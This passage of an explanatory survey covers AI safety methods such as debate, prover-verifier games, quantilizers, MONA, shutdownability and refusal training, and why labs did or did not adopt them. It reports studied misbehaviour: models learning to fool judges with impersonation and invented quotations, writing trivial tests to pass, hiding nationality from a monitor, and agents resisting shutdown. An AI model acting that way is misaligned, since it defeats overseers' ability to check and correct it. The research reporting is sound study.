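In the last column, an image counts as a win for the honest player only if that player beat all nine possible lies. The debaters were search programs that could query the judge without limit, and the researchers chose in advance which one would be honest. The experiment therefore shows that honesty was usually the winning strategy in this game, but not that training would make a model honest.

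Irving and colleagues hoped that models trained by debate would be about as strong as models trained without safety measures. They intended debate mainly for training, so a finished model could answer questions directly, without an opponent or a judge.

### Multiagent debate

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of the model behind ChatGPT answer a question, read each other's answers and update their own. In one problem about a treasure chest, one copy counted 225 gems and another 595. The first copy revised its answer to 560, then accepted the correct answer of 595.

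Multiagent debate with three copies and two rounds scored 85% on 100 GSM8K school mathematics problems, compared with 77% for a single answer and 81% for a majority vote. The lead over voting was about the size of the margin of error. On arithmetic, debate led voting by much more, 82% to 69%. Du and colleagues drew on Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, but they also called the 2018 proposal the most similar earlier work. It is therefore unclear whether multiagent debate needed alignment research.

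| | Debate as a safety method | Multiagent debate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Two opponents | Several copies, or different models |
| Incentive | Beat the other side | None, but prompts ask for an updated answer |
| Who decides | A weaker judge | The participants, by consensus or vote |
| When the models debate | Mainly during training | While answering |
| Purpose | Supervising answers the judge can't check alone | More accurate answers |

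Multiagent debate still had several models exchange arguments, but dropped the opposed incentives and the weak judge. In the 2018 design, a model that gives in to a false argument loses. Du and colleagues found their models "agreeable", perhaps because of RLHF, and sometimes the whole group confidently settled on a wrong answer.

### Whether it beats a vote

Debate also takes more computation than a single answer, so a fair test has to give other methods the same amount. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared nine versions of multiagent debate among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72% over seven tests, the best version of debate 74% and the vote 77%. Voting's lead came from the arithmetic test. On the other six tests, the vote and the best debate both averaged about 73%, but the vote needed less computation.

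Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They treat a model's belief as a tally of evidence, to which it adds one point for every answer it reads. If $a$ is the tally for the correct answer, $n$ the total tally and $c$ the number of correct answers among $m$ that it reads, its new belief in the correct answer is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{a+c}{n+m}$$

Suppose a model's tally is 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 60%. The model then reads five answers from copies that are also right 60% of the time. On average three are correct, and the new belief is $(3+3)/(5+5)$, or 60% again. Four correct answers would raise it to 70% and two would lower it to 50%, but the average stays at 60%.

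The result depends on the assumption that a correct answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Irving and colleagues hoped instead that truth would have an advantage in argument. When Choi and colleagues changed the procedure to give correct answers more influence, debate improved.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran a larger comparison with 23 open-weight models. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the control was a vote among nine independent answers.

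| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate still used 3.4 times as many tokens, because the agents had to reread each other's answers. Nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. Mixing different models did not help either, since mixed teams did about one percentage point worse in debate than in a vote. Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that may have affected other studies. Long debates exceeded the amount of text some models could read, and fixing this removed debate's 1.8-point deficit against voting.

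Other results are similar, with some exceptions. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of ten small models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as models correcting their own work alone, with equal or lower accuracy. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o inferred unstated product attributes from text and images, scoring 87.9% with debate and 86.7% with voting when each method used ten model calls. Researchers are still developing the method, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains reasoning models specifically to take part in debate. But most of the gain that made multiagent debate look like a capability technique comes from sampling several answers, which can be done without debate.

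### Debate before a weaker judge

Safety researchers kept both the opposing debaters and the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote passages to the judge, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

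| Help given to the judge | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them generate up to 16 arguments and picking the one most likely to persuade a judge. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. The result is some of the best evidence for the 2018 claim, since making models more persuasive helped the judge find the truth only when there was an opponent.

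But when the story is hidden from the judge, debaters can help just by showing the relevant passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate reliably improved on a judge answering alone, though, only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. A person supervising a more capable AI may have all the information and still not understand it.

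Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this harder case with programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Nearly all the improvement came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so debate in these tests looked much like the critique models that OpenAI had already built.

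Results also depend on who judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments on which about half of them started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than guessing between two options. Consultancy did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance. An earlier study of COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found that AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate after a debate than human judges were (78.5% versus 70.1%).

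*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters had no more success against them. The experiment assumed that the debaters would oppose each other in earnest, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Training by debate

Most of these studies used debate only to evaluate answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came closer to the original proposal by using it for reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. One model played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticized her solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

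Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. Alice's rewards rose while its accuracy fell, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without Bob, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between AI feedback and an answer key.

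Bob also learned to cheat. Without a length limit, Bob won almost every time because the judge favored long critiques. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also kept Bob from explaining subtle mistakes. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, Bob learned from the reward to attack them. With a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations, though letting Alice reply made up for much of that judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

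The experiment supports the entanglement explanation, because the same opponent that limited reward hacking also made the model better at mathematics. Any company that trains on tasks without an answer key would want both effects. But training was slower and more complicated, and the gain in peak accuracy was only about two points. It is also unclear whether the method would work on tasks without definite answers, where both safety researchers and product teams need it most.

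### Prover-verifier games

A correct answer is not much help to a supervisor who can't follow it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed that ordinary training can make a model's answers harder to follow. They rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. It became more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

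Their remedy was a game adapted from a 2021 proposal. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its pretraining computation scores them. The prover's instructions tell it to be either "helpful", which means writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky", which means writing wrong ones that do. Suppose a solution scores 0.8 above the average for its group. The prover's reward is then:

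| Role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In either role, a prover earns −1 for a solution that the verifier scores no higher than average, even if the solution is a correct one from the helpful prover. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, including the tricks that succeeded, so the prover has to find new tricks.

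Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those from the start of training, even though nobody had trained the model on human judgments of clarity. But the prover's accuracy improved only half as much as it did when training rewarded correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". This is an ordinary alignment tax, much less attractive to a developer than the negative tax OpenAI had claimed for process supervision a year earlier.

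The verifier's size also affected the results. Training against a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation produced weak provers with unclear solutions, while using a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow. The game required problems with known answers, as OpenAI's earlier verifiers had.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model find the answer and training another to explain it. They also saw a safety advantage, since pressure on a model's own reasoning might teach it to hide its intentions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) split the work this way between a "solver" and a "translator" and reports no legibility tax. The drawback is that people then check the translation and not the reasoning that produced the answer.

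### The "universal verifier"

In summer 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had difficulties developing GPT-5 and that researchers expected advances in reinforcement learning to help overcome them. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which draws on that reporting, describes a "universal verifier" that automatically rates the quality of answers, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. It says that OpenAI also used the verifier in the model that had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, it calls GPT-5's advances modest, so it is weak evidence that the verifier had produced a leap in capability.

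OpenAI's own statements are less specific. OpenAI wrote in GPT-5's system card that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The listed topics of *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), a MAD Podcast interview with OpenAI's Jerry Tworek, include verifiers and reward design. This confirms that OpenAI was interested in verifiers, but not that it had a universal one.

The evidence for a link to AI safety research is also weak. Kirchner and colleagues credit their project to the "Superalignment Games team", part of the group that OpenAI created to work on controlling superhuman AI and disbanded in May 2024. Three of the paper's six authors, including Jan Leike, had left OpenAI by the time the paper appeared. But The Decoder mentions neither Superalignment nor prover-verifier games. The word "verifier" is little evidence of a link, because OpenAI had been training verifiers for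 mathematics since 2021.

The reported system also had a different purpose from the 2024 game, which used a deliberately weak verifier to make solutions easier for people to check. The Decoder describes a system that rates quality, including on tasks with no answer key. That sounds closer to the AI judges that Moonshot and DeepSeek use to score open-ended answers. The description includes no sneaky prover and no attempt to make answers more legible.

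## Safety methods that were not absorbed

Quantilizers, impact penalties, safe interruptibility and MONA have stayed almost entirely in research papers. Refusal training and safety classifiers are standard in commercial products, but laboratories use them only to prevent harm, not to raise performance.

### Methods that limit optimization

An AI system that searches for the highest-scoring action will tend to find actions that score highly by mistake. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer avoids this by choosing at random among fairly good actions. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would start from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human trader might take, rank them by expected profit, and pick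 at random from, say, the top 1%.

If $D(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $q$ is the fraction that the quantilizer keeps, it chooses $a$ with probability at most $D(a)/q$. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \leq \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

Sampling from the top 1% therefore raises the expected harm at most a hundredfold. If one human trade in a million would cause a crash, the quantilizer causes a crash in at most one trade in 10,000, even if every such trade ranks in the top 1%. A system that maximized profit might cause a crash every time.

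The same restriction also reduces performance. A quantilizer picks the best action only occasionally, and it never picks an action that the trusted distribution leaves out, however good. MIRI acknowledged that this reduces the benefits of a very capable system along with the risks. The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. If a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% each time could make it up to a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

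*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three games with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its reward measured how far it leaned, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned over and fell. Quantilizers trained on the top-scoring human demonstrations beat the ordinary agents in all three games. But a model that imitated all the demonstrations, good and bad, did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of the games, so a developer could have gotten most of the safety benefit from plain imitation.

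Laboratories did adopt best-of-N selection, which is closely related to quantilizers. It chooses any given answer at most N times as often as the original model would, because each of the N samples has only the original chance of being that answer. Best-of-100 therefore has the same hundredfold bound as a quantilizer that keeps the top 1%. Developers adopted it because it finds better answers, and they choose N for performance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) had warned about the temptation to tune a quantilizer's percentage in the same way, since doing so seems to improve performance while raising the risk, possibly until a sudden failure. It also raised the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, which best-of-N leaves open by using whatever distribution the language model has.

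Impact penalties leave the search alone and subtract reward for large changes to the world. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, a method called attainable utility preservation. A factory robot that breaks a machine loses the ability to make anything with it, so the penalty discourages the damage even if nobody thought to forbid it. The reward is

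$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $Q_i$ is the future reward the agent could collect if it pursued auxiliary goal $i$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The auxiliary goals can even be random. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner.

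The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that made itself harder to switch off would gain ability. Penalizing gains causes much of the loss in performance, because acquiring tools, money or information also makes an agent better able to pursue other goals. In the tests, even reaching the goal was penalized, because it ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to do anything else. A goal worth 1 point was worth only $1 - \lambda$ after the penalty, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength. At the default $\lambda$ of 0.67, the agent still earned 0.33 for finishing, but with $\lambda$ above 1, it never finished. The simplest version also failed the off-switch test, because it compared each action with doing nothing for a single step, and disabling the switch made little difference that soon.

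### Agents that accept interruption

Safe interruptibility deals directly with the off-switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Because the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it may learn to stay inside, even though its owner prefers the outdoor work. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

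Some algorithms already have this property. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will take the best available action next, so an interruption doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually took next, even if an interruption forced it, but Orseau and Armstrong found a simple modification that fixes this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods also need modification. Laboratories train language models with algorithms from that family.

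An agent that ignores the chance of interruption gives up the reward it could have earned by avoiding interruptions. In one of the paper's examples, such an agent earns at most 1.75 once interruptions happen at least half the time, while an agent that avoids them earns 1.8. The loss is small here, but it could be large where interruptions are frequent and each one greatly reduces the reward.

Language-model agents rarely resist shutdown, which limits the commercial demand for a remedy. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into coding and command-line tasks and gave seven models a way to verify who had sent them. The models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. In one case, Kimi K3 read a token-budget warning with an instruction to stop immediately,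 but decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

Without the verification tool, shutdown resistance on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from zero to 23% for Claude Fable 5. But an agent's willingness to stop can also be exploited. When the researchers hid shutdown requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. Anyone who could plant text in a file could therefore halt its work, which customers would consider a defect.

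Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, which should remove the motive to resist shutdown. The team's post of the same title reports that after this training, the probability that a Qwen language model would give something up to influence when shutdown happened fell from 0.62 to 0.30. In separate tests on smaller reinforcement learning agents, those trained this way scored 11% to 18% higher than ordinary ones on the researchers' measure of usefulness. So a method for making agents accept shutdown does not have to reduce performance, at least in simple settings.

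### MONA and the value of surprising plans

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, prevents a system from learning reward hacks that take several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, from Google DeepMind, credit an action only with its immediate reward and with an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later:

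$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being correct but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The table uses invented rewards to show why ignoring coverage matters.

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | What ordinary training credits to the tests | What MONA credits to the tests |
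|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Trivial but correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training rewards a model for writing trivial tests because they make the next step easier, and the model trained this way learned to write them. MONA removes this incentive. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

A second experiment simulated loan decisions. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked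 for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA scored lower because it followed the rule against using nationality, and its score was close to the best possible under that rule.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on a frozen model's later decisions, the loan model again learned to pass on the nationality. This rules out automatic labels like Math-Shepherd's, which are based on the outcomes a step leads to.

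A broader limitation is that MONA can't teach a system plans whose value its overseer doesn't foresee. The researchers' example is "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have found it. Rewarding surprising moves is safe in Go because the score is reliable, but where the score is unreliable, a surprising plan may be a reward hack. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems much more capable than current ones. They considered the risks from current systems limited and recommended against training them with MONA. Its absence from products in 2025 therefore wasn't evidence that laboratories had rejected it for commercial reasons.

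### What refusal training costs

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests because answering them could harm people and damage the company. Refusals seldom help an ordinary customer, and unnecessary ones are annoying. Refusal training can also weaken unrelated abilities. Researchers often call this alignment tax a safety tax, and *SAVeR²* (2026) measures it as the drop in reasoning performance during safety training.

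Reasoning models seem especially prone to a trade-off between safety and capability. In *Safety Tax* (2025), reasoning training made models better at solving problems but less safe, and later safety training restored their safety but made their reasoning worse. The survey *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that compared two safety datasets. The dataset that made the model safer also did more damage to its general abilities.

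The survey defines the tax as something safety training "will inevitably" impose, but later research gives reasons to doubt this. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety examples improves the trade-off, and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples instead of copying a larger model's, and reports favorable trade-offs on two families of models. If that result holds, part of the tax comes from making a model imitate unfamiliar text rather than from the refusals themselves. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together, without assuming that one must fall as the other rises.

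The same survey discusses evidence that some kinds of post-training alter a model's refusals more readily than its broader knowledge and reasoning. Researchers have traced refusals in some models to a few localized components. This would help explain how refusal training can require few resources, but it would also mean that an attacker could remove the refusals without making the model less capable.

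### Adversarial training, unlearning and classifiers

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. The search takes computation, and a model trained to refuse disguised harmful requests may also refuse innocent ones. Image classifiers trained this way usually become less accurate on ordinary pictures. The protection is also incomplete. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which RLHF, training on good examples and adversarial training together could fail to remove a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a planted trigger appears in the prompt.

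Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. It can hardly become a capability method, because its purpose is to take a capability away. It is unclear how much other knowledge is lost in the process. The WMDP Benchmark, a 2024 paper that introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, reports that unlearning cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by only one point, but such averages can hide larger losses in related subjects. A vaccine researcher may need much of the knowledge that unlearning removes.

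A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. It doesn't change the assistant's parameters, so it can't make the assistant worse at mathematics. However, it requires extra computation and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a set of classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed for answering and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A company might accept these drawbacks for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but the classifiers don't improve the code that the model writes for customers.

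### Alignment pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, moved safety training into pretraining. They suspected that language models learn to misbehave partly from text about misbehaving AI systems, in fiction and in safety research. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and made about 1% of the text synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. Adding these documents reduced the rate at which models chose the misaligned option in test scenarios from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios from sources that the documents did not cover.

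Removing most text about AI helped less, reducing the first figure only to 31%. The added documents still helped after the researchers gave the models the same post-training and a prompt asking for good behavior. Misalignment rates were then 34% without the documents and 9% with them. However, the scenarios offered only two options, and the models were too weak for realistic tests in which an agent acts over many steps.

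The researchers describe the effect on capability as marginal. The table shows scores after post-training for several versions that differ in when the synthetic documents were added.

| When training included the documents | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 35% | 66% | 49% |
| Throughout | 51% | 30% | 55% | 45% |
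| Last tenth of pretraining | 47% | 37% | 58% | 47% |
| Short extra stage at the end | 47% | 36% | 63% | 47% |

An average loss of two to four points may not be marginal to a company that competes on benchmarks, and some individual losses are larger. But each model took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so the researchers could not afford to repeat the runs to find out how much of the difference was chance.

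Like the InstructGPT researchers, Tice and colleagues expect a high alignment tax to discourage adoption, and they add that a method should be simple to implement. Their method, alignment pretraining, needs extra documents but no new algorithm. Dung and Mai argue that building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010 would prevent catastrophes but is not a workable plan, because so many developers would gain by ignoring the rule. Anthropic has run experiments similar to alignment pretraining, using documents about its constitution and stories of well-behaved AI systems, which fits what Tice and colleagues expect. A low tax and simple implementation may therefore be enough for a laboratory to use a method for safety, even if the method never becomes a way to raise performance.

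### Interpretability and weak-to-strong generalization

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior by studying its internal computations, has had some effect on capability. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Researchers at Stanford then used a simplified version of this task to find out what competing architectures lacked. They designed H3, an architecture meant to handle long texts more efficiently than a Transformer. Mamba later built on H3, and some commercial models now mix Mamba layers with Transformer layers.

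Interpretability made a modest contribution to these architectures by supplying a useful diagnostic test, but the efficient computation that makes them attractive came from elsewhere. None of the large gains from RLHF, verifiers or reinforcement learning on checkable answers depended on understanding a model's internals.

Researchers have also begun to use interpretability to change models. Dung and Mai describe representation engineering, which finds a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens it. A related method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into more specific concepts, could allow finer control, but they are hard to scale and evaluate. A reliable way to make a model more honest would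 also be valuable in a product, but for now ordinary post-training is an easier way to improve a model, because developers can reward the behavior they want without finding its internal cause.

Weak-to-strong generalization was OpenAI's attempt in 2023 to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Collin Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the person. The small model labeled examples, often wrongly, and a much larger model learned from those labels. The researchers measured how much of the large model's advantage survived:

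$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If a small model scores 60%, and a large model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the small model's labels recover half of the 30-point gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5 when trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. Dung and Mai note that the effect did not appear on every task. It was stronger when training increased the large model's confidence in its own predictions, and when a chain of progressively larger models each taught the next.

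The method is appealing as a capability technique because it could produce a model better than its training labels. In 2024, for example, Yuqing Yang, Yan Ma and Pengfei Liu used it with smaller models to improve the mathematical reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Other researchers tried to explain how a model can outperform its labels. One explanation is that some examples contain both a simple pattern that the weak model recognizes and a harder one that only the strong model can learn.

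Most developers have little use for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. If an even stronger model is available, that model can be the teacher instead, as when Google's researchers used a larger model to supply AI feedback. Frontier laboratories have no such model, but they can reward correct answers in mathematics and coding or let a model judge its own work. Weak-to-strong generalization matters most when no good judge exists, which is what it was designed for, and it has remained mainly a research topic.

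### Why these methods stayed outside

Many of the unused methods limit optimization. Quantilizers sample from the top-ranked actions instead of always choosing the best one, impact penalties discourage gains in ability, and MONA ignores later rewards. Keeping training pressure off a model's chain of thought is a similar limit. A developer who trusts the reward has reason to avoid these limits.

Laboratories did adopt one limit on optimization, the KL penalty in RLHF. Without it, models wrote nonsense that got high scores, and anyone reading the output could see the problem. Developers will accept a restriction when the harm it prevents shows up in ordinary use.

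More of the methods were not absorbed because their benefits rarely appear. Customers notice better code every day, but they would notice a working safety classifier only if it blocked a dangerous request, and few will ever see an agent resist shutdown. A company can test within weeks whether RLHF improves its product, but it has no comparable way to learn whether unlearning prevented an attack. The shutdown training by Cullen and colleagues has no obvious commercial attraction, despite its good results on usefulness, because it mainly protects against agents resisting shutdown, which current models seldom do.

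Weak evidence is another obstacle. Researchers have tested quantilizers and impact penalties mostly in small games, so a laboratory that wanted to use them in a language model would have to do much of the development itself. Independent checks are also scarce. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small, and Navaie coded it alone. Navaie also points out that safety research has to show that a system will not do something even under pressure, which is much harder than showing that it can do something. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time could be an excellent product and still fail catastrophically in the remaining 0.1% of cases.

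However, evidence is lacking partly because these methods were not adopted. RLHF also began with simulated robots and video games, and it became well understood because companies had a reason to keep working on it. No company has had a comparable reason to study impact penalties, so nobody knows how much one would reduce a modern agent's performance.

If laboratories adopt methods for their visible benefits, MONA is the most likely of these methods to be adopted. In its programming experiment, it produced better code than ordinary training did, because the ordinarily trained model had learned to exploit its own tests. More companies may run into that problem in their products as they train agents on longer tasks with less reliable rewards.

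## How alignment researchers weighed the risk of speeding up AI

RLHF makes AI systems more useful, unlike quantilizers and impact penalties, which stayed out of commercial AI partly because they make systems less useful. Some alignment researchers concluded that developing RLHF had done more harm than good because it brought dangerous AI closer. Paul Christiano replied to them in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

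### Christiano's defense of RLHF

Christiano's defense rests on a view he had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected problems with this method. Consequences are hard to judge, and a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop obeying, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. But many of the proposed remedies, including debate, also need a model to learn from judgments that take a lot of work to produce, so he thought researchers had to get the basic version working first.

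He also thought that few people would work on a speculative flaw in a method that nobody had built. Once RLHF existed, researchers could observe how it failed. They would also gain practice in turning ideas into working systems, which they would never get if the alignment field avoided everything useful.

Christiano argued that safety researchers do little to speed up AI because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it. He estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their work's effects on capabilities, they would speed up progress by less than 1%, while adding a tenth more capability researchers might speed it up by 3%. He also expected other people to develop RLHF once it mattered commercially.

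Christiano thought delay was also harmful because it creates an overhang, a stock of unused potential that somebody can later exploit all at once. If developers hold back methods that make models useful, the public underestimates what the models can do, and change is more abrupt when it comes. For the same reason, he preferred a world in which training a transformative AI system costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, since low spending leaves room for a sudden increase. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of delay. That conclusion depends on his belief that most effective safety work will happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so extra years before then are worth less. One reader replied that delaying and then not rushing would be better still.

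Other critics said that RLHF hides problems, since it trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad but leaves behavior that only looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with weak evaluators and have stronger ones check the results. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind later took a similar approach, using a weak judge for training and an answer key to measure how much the model had fooled the judge.

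In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He guessed that this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

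He wrote that each project to improve RLHF needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as the difficulty of training AI to give correct answers where people can't easily judge them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had argued that training on human feedback alone would probably lead to an AI takeover, took a similar position in 2022. She thought the early work had been useful as a foundation for debate and a baseline for comparing other methods, but that safety researchers shouldn't spend much more time refining it.

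### Habryka's estimate

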